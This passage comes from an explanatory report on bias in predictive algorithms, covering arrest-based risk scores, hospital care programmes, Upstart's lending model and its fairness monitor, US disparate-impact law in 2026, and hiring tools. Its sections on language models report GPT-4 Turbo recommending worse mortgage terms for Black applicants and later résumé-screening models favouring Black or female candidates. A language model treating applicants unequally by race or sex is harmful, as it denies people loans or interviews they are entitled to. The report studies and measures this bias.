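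There is evidence that enforcement varies in this way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that predictions can amplify the error if police watch a neighbourhood more closely because their records show more crime there.

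Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. The person in that area probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime was more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, this person is less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model then makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

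Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule for models that are linear in the feature in question. If *X* stands for the other features and *Z* for the neighbourhood, developers should leave *Z* out when

Cov(*T*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*L*, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs.

Among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is associated with higher values of the label but lower values of the true outcome, or the reverse. Developers can compute the feature's association with the label from their data, but in criminal justice they cannot compute its association with the true outcome, because they cannot observe that outcome.

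The researchers applied this to 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. They trained their models on real rearrests and simulated the crimes under different assumptions about how the neighbourhood affects offending. The model without neighbourhood data predicted crime better than the model with it if people from heavily policed areas offended less than otherwise similar people elsewhere, and worse if they offended sufficiently more. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

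Comparing scores with rearrests cannot expose the problem, because both depend on arrest records. Jacobs and Wallach describe this kind of shared flaw. In the example with two groups, a score that matched the 20% and 30% rearrest rates would pass a calibration test. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) examines the bias that enters evaluations when researchers use arrests as a proxy for crime.

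Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this point against the claim that making COMPAS fairer would endanger the public. That claim assumes that fairer scores would predict rearrest less accurately. They argue that if rearrest exaggerates the risk posed by Black defendants, a correction could reduce that accuracy and still bring the scores closer to real offending. They also find that common prediction models add to the racial bias in the COMPAS data. Their argument shows that a loss of accuracy need not mean a loss of safety. But, as they acknowledge, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so how much closer a corrected score would come to real offending depends on assumptions about the error in arrests.

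### Wrong labels and missing people

Developers often respond to concerns about bias by collecting more data on under-represented groups. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much under-representation matters compared with errors in the labels. They altered the training data, but not the test data, in seven datasets that are popular in fairness research. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. A favourable label might be a high income, no reoffending, or a disease that would entitle someone to treatment.

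They then measured how often the models recognised people who really had the favourable label. The table shows the gap in this rate between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points, for five of their eight comparisons.

| Data and groups | Undamaged data | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
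| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| COMPAS, white and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In the income data, changing a fifth of women's favourable labels did as much damage as removing every woman from the training set. Removing a group usually made little difference, probably because the patterns the models learned from one group also held for the other. Wrong labels did the most harm where the remaining features were strong proxies for a person's group, as in the income and X-ray data. The proxies for race were much weaker in the COMPAS and employment data.

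Ceccon and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, including the COMPAS labels, which come from arrest records, so the small changes in the COMPAS row do not show that rearrest is a sound measure of crime. The results do show that a company can offer a representative training set as evidence of fairness while its labels remain badly biased. IntelliVision's "millions of faces", for instance, would have been weak evidence of fairness even if every image had shown a different person.

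### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Wang and colleagues think the choice of label is only part of the problem. They object to what they call predictive optimization, in which an institution uses machine learning to predict a person's future, then bases a decision about that person on it. Their definition excludes software that applies fixed rules for benefits or imitates how teachers graded past essays. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and Impact Pro.

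Developers of these systems typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that undermine those promises, including the mismatch between target and goal. They argue that the flaws arise from steps common to all such systems, so developers cannot remove the flaws without losing much of what made the approach attractive. They conclude that such a system should be presumed illegitimate until its developer justifies it. They point out that civil society groups now usually bear the burden of proving harm.

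Several of the flaws would remain even with a perfect label. A correct prediction may not show what to do. A university might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring will not help if the student is leaving because they are moving to another city. Past treatment also shapes the records. One hospital algorithm rated patients with asthma as having a low risk of readmission because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, which lowered their risk.

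Some outcomes are also hard to predict. In 2017, Epic, a large health software company, released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A common measure of such tools is the probability that they rank a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study found a score of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling a single version for all hospitals.

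Explaining decisions and hearing appeals take staff time, which reduces the promised savings. People may also change their behaviour in response to a score. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys partly by predicting how long each patient would live after a transplant. Critics feared this would discourage patients from looking after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant. This was one reason the proposal failed.

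Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. But they chose the systems partly because the stakes were high, and much of the evidence is partial, including all of it for one life insurance tool. Their survey is a good reason to demand justification in advance, but it does not show that each system is worse than the available alternatives. They acknowledge that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that simple rules can be crude. Their suggestions include simpler models, rules based on broad categories, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard.

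### How far a better label can go

Obermeyer and colleagues are more hopeful, and conclude from Impact Pro that developers can fix biased labels. The 84% reduction required no new patients, features or training method. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that even a developer who has only cost data to use as a label can do better. Using a synthetic version of Obermeyer's dataset, they trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features and the other on the 128 that remained after removing demographics and past spending. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

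A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, and it misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients have less access to doctors, the new label probably still understates their needs. The 84% reduction was also measured in excess chronic conditions, and the new label was partly a prediction of health, so the test was biased towards the new label. An independent check, such as blood tests on a random sample of patients, would be stronger evidence.

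A better measure of illness also doesn't show who would benefit from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume the sickest patients will benefit most. A hospital could test this by enrolling some eligible patients at random and comparing their health with that of the others. Wang and colleagues accept that such methods could address part of their objection, but point out that experiments take time and the results may not carry over to other places. If each hospital needed a new trial, a developer could no longer sell a product that is ready to use on purchase.

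*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers a way to decide between repairing a tool and abandoning it. It proposes that institutions ask whether the prediction task is legitimate and the data are suitable before they build anything. A hospital can compare predicted costs with diagnoses and laboratory results and replace cost as the prediction target if they disagree, but a court has no comparable record of undetected crime.

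The consequences differ too. Wang and colleagues hold that a system that imposes a burden, such as detention, needs a stronger justification than one that offers an opportunity. On both counts, the case for repair is better for care programmes than for pre-trial detention. Courts can also pursue some goals without prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, helping defendants get to court instead of punishing those predicted to miss their hearings.

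## Leaving race out of the model: lending

The hospital software in the last section underestimated Black patients' needs without using race as an input. US credit models leave race out too, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, generally forbids lenders to use it. A lender can therefore truthfully say that race is not an input to its model, but race can still affect the score in several ways.

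### How race influences a model that cannot see it

The most familiar way is through correlated inputs. Suppose a lender's officers used to charge people in group B higher interest rates, which made them more likely to default. Let *L* be the label (default), *X* a permitted input such as a measure of the applicant's neighbourhood, and *R* membership of group B, each measured as a difference from its average. Suppose also that

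*L* = *bX* + *cR* + random noise,

and that *dX* is the best linear prediction of *R* from *X*. A linear model that sees only *X* will then give it a weight of

*b* + *cd*.

The first term is what the neighbourhood itself contributes. The second is the effect of group membership, which the model has picked up through the neighbourhood. If *b* is zero, the input is useful only as a stand-in for the group. Lawyers call an input a close proxy if its predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected attribute, and they commonly treat its use as disparate treatment. Many ordinary inputs have some of both terms, so keeping them lets some of the effect of group membership into the score, though deleting them would make the model less accurate.

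Inputs can also reveal race in combination when none of them does so alone. The table invents 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| City address, phone contract | 10 | 40 |
| City address, prepaid phone | 40 | 10 |
| Suburban address, phone contract | 40 | 10 |
| Suburban address, prepaid phone | 10 | 40 |

Half of each group lives in the city and half of each group has a phone contract, so neither fact alone helps predict a person's group. But 80 of the 100 people in the first and last rows belong to group B. A flexible machine-learning model can learn to combine the two facts during training without being programmed to, and a reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time will not detect the problem.

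The third way needs no proxy. A thin credit file, one with few past loans or payments, gives a model little information, so scores for people with thin files are noisier. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 low-risk applicants, who default 5% of the time, and 500 high-risk applicants, who default 15% of the time. The model sorts applicants correctly 90% of the time in group A, but only 60% of the time in group B, which has thinner files.

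| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate of those rated low-risk | 6% | 9% |
| Default rate of those rated high-risk | 14% | 11% |
| Low-risk applicants approved, cut-off 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Low-risk applicants approved, cut-off 8% | 90% | 0% |

The groups are equally creditworthy, and the model can give everyone a correctly calibrated score. With a cut-off of 10% it approves 500 people in each group, so the adverse impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet it refuses 40% of group B's low-risk applicants and 10% of group A's. With a stricter cut-off of 8%, nobody in group B gets a loan, because no one there has a file good enough to prove they are safe. (A lax cut-off of 12% would have the opposite effect and approve everyone in group B.)

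In the 2021 paper *How Costly Is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups. The imprecision came mainly from thin files, which contain little credit history, and much less from the way the scoring models were built, including the ban on using race. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the disparities in mortgage approval rates by about half. That estimate comes from an economic model of the mortgage market, not a trial, but it suggests that lenders should look for more information about people with thin files.

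### Upstart's promise of wider access

Upstart Network is a US company whose software prices and approves consumer loans for banks and investors. It launched its platform in 2014 with the stated aim of using unconventional data, including education, to approve more borrowers, particularly those with limited credit histories. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on consumer credit, published results that Upstart had given it. In those results, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with increases across the racial groups tested.

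Those results support the claim of wider access, but they are weak evidence about gaps between groups. If replacing a traditional model with a new one raises approval rates by a quarter in both groups, from 24% to 30% for group B and from 30% to 37.5% for group A, the adverse impact ratio stays at 0.80.

In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, published "Educational Redlining". Redlining originally meant refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, often because of their residents' race. The group reported that the lender Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Five Democratic senators wrote to Upstart and other lenders.

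That December the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm took no position on the original complaint, which was based on a different method and far less access to the model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the firm's four public reports, describes two changes Upstart made before testing began.

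Upstart stopped grouping colleges by the average admission test scores of their incoming students and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. Income is closer to what a lender wants to know, but it also reflects any discrimination that graduates meet in the job market. Upstart therefore "normalised" minority-serving institutions, which it defined as schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. It compared graduates' income at each of these schools with the average for minority-serving schools, and at every other school with the average for the rest. If graduates of minority-serving schools earned $40,000 on average and other graduates $50,000, a minority-serving school whose graduates earned $44,000 would be 10% above its group's average. The model would treat it like a school in the other group whose graduates earned $55,000.

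This removes the average difference between the two categories of school, but the result depends on the cutoff Upstart chose between them. A college can qualify as Hispanic-serving under federal law when a quarter of its students are Hispanic, so many Hispanic-serving colleges would have received no adjustment. Upstart also had to take account of race to make the correction, since it needed to know each school's racial make-up to stop the school from acting as a proxy for race.

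### No close proxies, and still a gap

Relman Colfax tested whether any single input was likely to be a close proxy and found none for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the firm found no evidence that this was the main reason they predicted repayment. It also warned that its method could not examine the combinations of inputs a machine-learning model forms internally, so it could not rule out proxies like the one in the phone and address example.

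Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), found adverse approval gaps for Black, Hispanic and female applicants. Only the gap for Black applicants was large enough to matter by the report's standard, an adverse impact ratio below 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The exact ratio is withheld from the public version. Relman Colfax stressed that such a gap does not by itself show a violation, and that the firm often finds one in other lenders' models.

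When the parties announced the end of the monitorship, they left out some of the monitor's qualifications. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive welcomed the monitor's confirmation that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities" or include variables that implicate race. The Center, one of Upstart's critics, also said that the monitor had found no pricing disparities. The monitor, Relman Colfax, had found somewhat higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female borrowers, all below its threshold for concern, and had said that it could not conclusively exclude proxies.

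The tests had other limits. Like the invented lender's records, Upstart's training data covered only people who had received a loan. The monitor also did not study marketing, though it warned in its final report that a lender should take little comfort from finding no gap in its approvals if marketing has already screened out disadvantaged applicants.

### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

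Under disparate impact law, the gap for Black applicants raised the question of whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. To look for one, Relman Colfax and its statisticians trained many versions of the model, leaving out different inputs and changing the training settings. They measured each version with Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment, because investors earn less interest when borrowers repay early. Most versions were much less accurate or did not narrow the gap. The 2022 report focuses on two of the others.

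| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, and at least 0.90 for every group |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Predicting default alone | About the same | Misses more defaulters, wrongly flags fewer good payers |

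Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so its direct revenue would have risen under either model. Its partners would have borne the expected losses and could then have taken their money elsewhere. The profit estimates also assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's behaviour correctly, although the monitor found that the model overpredicted default.

The two sides disagreed over whether a model like Model 2 was accurate enough. They agreed that any measurement of error is uncertain, but they compared models differently. The invented figures below show the errors of two models on the same five samples of borrowers.

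| Sample | Current model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| 2 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 3 | 980 | 985 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,020 | 1,026 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,004 | 4 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

Upstart's method uses the last column. Samples that are hard to predict tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting one model's error from the other's removes most of that variation. The average difference has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of only about 0.4 points. A 5-point difference is therefore almost certainly real, and Upstart would reject the alternative model.

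Relman Colfax's method uses the spread in the current model's column. The standard error of its average is about 7 points, so the current model could easily average 1,005 on a fresh set of samples. If the lender accepts a model that might perform that badly, the argument goes, it can hardly say that an alternative with an expected error of 1,005 fails to meet its needs. The monitor called this range of likely averages the uncertainty interval and set it at one standard error either side of the average, which covers about 68% of likely results. For Upstart's model, the interval was 10 points either way. Model 2 fell inside it and Model 4 fell outside.

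Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but it does not show whether the difference matters to the business, which the monitor was trying to determine. Upstart argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible because its investors are highly sensitive to errors. How it chooses models gives this some support. It typically adopts a new model only if the error score improves by at least 1 point, and Model 2 was 4.8 points worse.

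The monitor's best evidence came from a test on later loans. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five subsets. A difference that nearly disappears within months is a poor reason to reject a fairer model. But this was one experiment, and the monitor had used data from after 2018 to decide which inputs to drop, which may have helped the alternative.

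The uncertainty interval also has a weakness, because it shrinks as the number of samples grows, but the commercial importance of an error does not. Relman Colfax calculated that the 15 or more samples Upstart uses would give an interval of about 5 points, which Model 2 would only just have met. Some lenders use a more direct standard, accepting a fairer model if the loss of accuracy is one they would already tolerate. If they would keep using a model until its accuracy had fallen by, say, 5%, they accept a fairer alternative that is up to 5% less accurate.

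No one adopted Model 2, because Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but not the uncertainty interval, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 with the two sides at an impasse.

Upstart and Relman Colfax also disagreed about when to use a stronger method of searching for alternatives. Upstart agreed to look for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90, and it had developed a new technique that uses a second model to find and help reduce disparities in the first. Citing operating costs, it planned to use this technique only when a ratio fell below 0.80 or the model overpredicted default for a protected group. Relman Colfax wanted it used whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants has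 been made public only as "below 90%", so outsiders cannot tell whether the technique would have been used, under Upstart's plan, on the gap that prompted the search.

The monitor's wider concern was that a lender could run an elaborate search for fairer models and never adopt one. A model built to minimise one error score will usually beat fairer versions on that score, so a rule requiring equal accuracy will exclude nearly all of them. The testing programme then risks becoming "window-dressing". A well-documented search would be what this report earlier called an evidence measure, one that improves while the gap does not change. There is no proof that this happened at Upstart, which said its approach could substantially reduce disparities. The monitor did not verify that claim, and it conceded that a court might prefer Upstart's standard.

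### Where automation narrowed the gap

Upstart's monitor compared the company's model with other possible models, not with human loan officers. Research comparing automated with conventional lending gives some support to the promise of less bias.

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues studied US mortgages in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, published in 2022. Two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many of these loans against default and charge lenders according to a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, so any difference in their interest rates must have another cause. An early version of the paper found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest on loans to buy a home, and that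 this gap was about 40% smaller at fintech lenders, which handle applications online.

The published version is less favourable to the algorithms. It found similar gaps at fintech and other lenders for mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps only on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders charge more where competition is weak or borrowers are less likely to shop around. An algorithm can learn to do this from data without prejudice, so removing the loan officer may leave that part of the gap in place.

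The evidence from the pandemic is stronger. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government guaranteed loans to small firms, so private lenders carried no credit risk but still chose whom to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, by Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues, found that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When conventional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Differences in where firms applied, their existing bank relationships, their performance and fraud did not fully explain the pattern.

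The change within the banks is persuasive because the institutions were the same before and after automation. Howell and colleagues attribute it partly to the removal of human bias and partly to automation making small loans worthwhile and extending the banks' geographic reach. But these lenders mostly had to process forms and did not have to predict who would repay, so two major problems in ordinary credit models, noise from thin files and biased labels, could do little harm.

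### Language models as underwriters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also assess loan applications. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, a 2024 paper by Donald Bowen, McKay Price and colleagues, used 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 to test OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers made six versions of each application, 6,000 in all, by combining three different credit scores with a description of the applicant as either Black or white. They asked the model whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

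The model recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher rates, than white applicants with identical finances. At the lowest credit score, 640, it approved about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. The researchers found similar disparities in models from three leading companies, though these models are all now several generations old.

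Telling the model to decide without bias eliminated the approval gap and considerably reduced the gap in interest rates. No one has found such a simple remedy for bias in loan officers. But the experiment explicitly stated each applicant's race, which a real lender would not do. A model that ignores an explicit label may still respond to a name, a college or an address, and it can give even-handed answers while still representing applicants in biased ways internally. A lender that reported only the improved result would be relying on a test of the easiest case.

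### The law since July 2026

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about the meaning of one sentence in the official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that sentence, a practice with a disparate impact may be illegal unless it meets a business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule removing this test, effective 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", the older name for disparate impact.

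The CFPB's main reason for the rule was the wording of the statute. It called the need to match the regulation to that wording "paramount", as quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It also noted that the Supreme Court has not found that every anti-discrimination law allows disparate impact claims, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

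The Federal Trade Commission followed on 7 August. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* says that the agency will no longer bring any disparate impact cases and argues that it never had the authority to do so. The statement also argues against the doctrine itself, saying that differences between groups can have many innocent causes and that the only reliable way for a business to avoid liability is to balance its results by race, which is itself discrimination. It also objects to the common practice of guessing people's race from their surnames and addresses when lenders have no record of it, because the method makes many errors for minorities. The agency also loosened the terms of three earlier settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*.

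The Upstart case is a useful test of the argument about racial balancing. Neither Model 2 nor Model 4 would have used an applicant's race, and the monitor's rules excluded any alternative that created a significant new gap for another protected group. The monitor did not ask for equal approval rates, and it declined to recommend Model 4, which came closer to them. Yet it would have chosen Model 2 over a slightly more accurate model because of Model 2's racial results. Critics of disparate impact consider that choice a racial decision, and others can dispute this while agreeing with them on every fact about Model 2.

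On the legal question, NCLC replies that Congress modelled the credit law on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate impact, and that regulators and courts read the credit law the same way for about 50 years. The Supreme Court has not decided whether disparate impact applies to credit. Since a 2024 ruling, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a borrower can still ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading.

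Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, with Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, among its lawyers. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston on 29 October (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out the plaintiffs' case, including their objections to new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and to a narrower ban on discouraging applicants.

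The discouragement rule applies before people apply for a loan, a stage that tests of a model do not cover. It used to cover "acts or practices" that might put people off applying because of a protected characteristic. It now covers only words and images, so a decision about where to open branches or place advertisements no longer counts by itself, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. To break the rule, the lender must also have had reason to know that its message would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of such a characteristic. The invented lender that raised its ratio by warning off people with short credit histories would be hard to challenge under this wording, because it never mentioned race.

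Disparate treatment remains illegal, and so does using a neutral-looking input as a proxy to intentionally favour or harm a group. That wording could create legal problems for well-meant corrections. Upstart's adjustment for minority-serving schools deliberately used their racial make-up to offset a disadvantage, while unadjusted graduate incomes would have been neutral on their face. It is uncertain whether a court would object to the adjustment.

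Disparate impact claims also survive under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, loans secured on a home and loans for home improvements. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its regulation on them, but NCLC notes that this would not change the statute. For car loans, credit cards and most personal loans, including much of what Upstart handles, borrowers must rely on state law. California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026.

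Lenders are now contesting the state rules too. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the industry group has asked a federal court to strike down the rule. The group argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. If the court agrees, lenders in other states could use the same argument against a duty to adopt less discriminatory models.

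## Learning from past human choices: hiring

A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid. An employer learns much less about its applicants, because people disagree about what makes a good employee and the employer doesn't see how the applicants it rejects perform elsewhere. Developers of hiring software have therefore often trained models to predict whom recruiters would have chosen, using past human decisions as the target variable. If those recruiters were biased, the model can learn their bias and apply it more systematically than they did.

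### Many recruiters, one rule

Suppose an employer has 100 interview slots and 200 equally qualified applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Some recruiters mark group B down, others don't, and chance also affects whom they choose. In total, the recruiters interview 55 people from group A and 45 from group B.

The employer then removes the names from thousands of these decisions and trains a model on them, but other details in the files still reveal each person's group. The most accurate prediction is a 55% chance of an interview for everyone in group A and 45% for everyone in group B. When the employer gives its 100 slots to the applicants with the highest scores, all 100 slots go to group A.

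Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so the result would rarely be this extreme, but the example shows how a ranking can turn a modest average preference into a firm rule. The new system also gives the same file the same score whoever is on duty. This consistency can help. In the hiring experiment by Kline and colleagues, companies with centralised callbacks had smaller racial gaps. But consistency is evidence only that the employer applies one rule to everyone, and that rule may be a bad one.

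A shared model can also change an applicant's chances across the whole job market. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of an interview at each of ten employers that decide independently. The chance of at least one interview is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 0.89.

If ten employers all use the same model with the same settings, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance that someone who applies to all ten gets at least one interview falls to 20%. Each employer still interviews a fifth of its applicants, so none of them would notice the change in its own figures.

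### St George's and Amazon

In the late 1970s, an admissions dean at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the first screening of applications, hoping to save time and make the process more consistent. In a trial, the program's decisions matched those of the human selectors 90% to 95% of the time. It also marked down women and people with non-European names, as the selectors had. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated.

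*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) quotes the British Medical Journal's verdict that the software added no bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The school had tested the program by how closely it agreed with the selectors, so a fairer program would have scored worse. But investigators could find the penalties in the code, which supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that software can make discrimination easier to prove.

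Amazon began building a tool in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, the company trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the tool treat these terms neutrally but could not be sure it would not penalise others, and Amazon abandoned the project. The case shows what a model can learn from past applications, but Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so it may not have affected any hiring decisions.

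### Biased labels and missing information

The usual explanation for Amazon's failure is that the model learned from biased hiring decisions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that missing information could have had the same effect. If a model has no data on something that matters for the job and is more common among men, it may use signs that an applicant is male as a substitute, even when every past decision was fair.

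To separate the two causes, the researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then added an average of *b* points to men's scores, subtracted the same from women's, and trained models on the altered scores. The models received each application mainly as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text.

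The researchers also rewrote every application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and measured how much the predicted score changed. Their formula for the average advantage of the male version is

*m* + 2*b* × *r*.

Here *m* is the advantage that remains when the labels are unbiased, and *r* measures how strongly the embedding reveals gender. In their data *m* was −0.67 points and *r* was 0.912. With *b* = 1, the male version therefore gains −0.67 + 1.82 = 1.15 points.

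The negative *m* means a model trained on the original scores was biased against men. Isley and colleagues attribute this bias to missing information, because it almost disappeared when they gave the model more detail, including past academic performance.

By the same formula, the two faults cancel out when *b* is about 0.37. An auditor who compared male and female versions of each application would then find no average gap, even though the model had learned from biased labels and lacked relevant information. Fixing the model would require both correcting the labels and supplying the missing information.

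The researchers replaced words such as "he" and "she" with neutral ones before computing the embeddings, but this hid gender only partly. A model could still tell a random woman's application from a random man's about 81% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the original text.

Their alternative, rubric embeddings, limits the model to facts that experts consider relevant. With the programme's admissions staff, they drew up 396 measures, such as the grade in a particular course, years of work in a sector or the strength of a recommendation. A language model scored each application on these measures, and the prediction model used the results. It showed almost no gender bias at any level of *b*. The top 20% of applicants it selected included more women and had higher original scores than those selected by the other methods. With ordinary embeddings and the largest bias in the labels, there were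 almost no women in the top 20%.

This is strong evidence about the kind of bias the researchers added, which depended only on gender. Bias in real labels can be subtler. If women do more public service, for example, biased selectors may undervalue public service itself, and a rubric model would learn to do the same. The test also favoured the rubric somewhat, because the admissions staff who helped write the rubric worked for the programme whose scores counted as the truth.

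### Language models that screen résumés

Employers can now screen résumés with a general-purpose language model without training it on their past hiring decisions. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, after which its developer has trained it further to behave well. It may still have the biases in that writing, or it may overcorrect for them.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the method of Kline and colleagues to 14 models. For each model, they made 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level job advertisements. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows five results.

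| Model | Released | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.6 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap |

Only pairs that received different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1%. This is close to the gap in real employers' callbacks in the original experiment. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names. Most of the later models also favoured women.

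Gao and colleagues suspect that developers reversed the direction of the bias by training against it, but they did not test this, and they had only one model from 2023. If they are right, some of the bias moved from one group to another, and a developer that checked only for bias against Black applicants would have counted the training as a success.

#### Realistic prompts and recognisable tests

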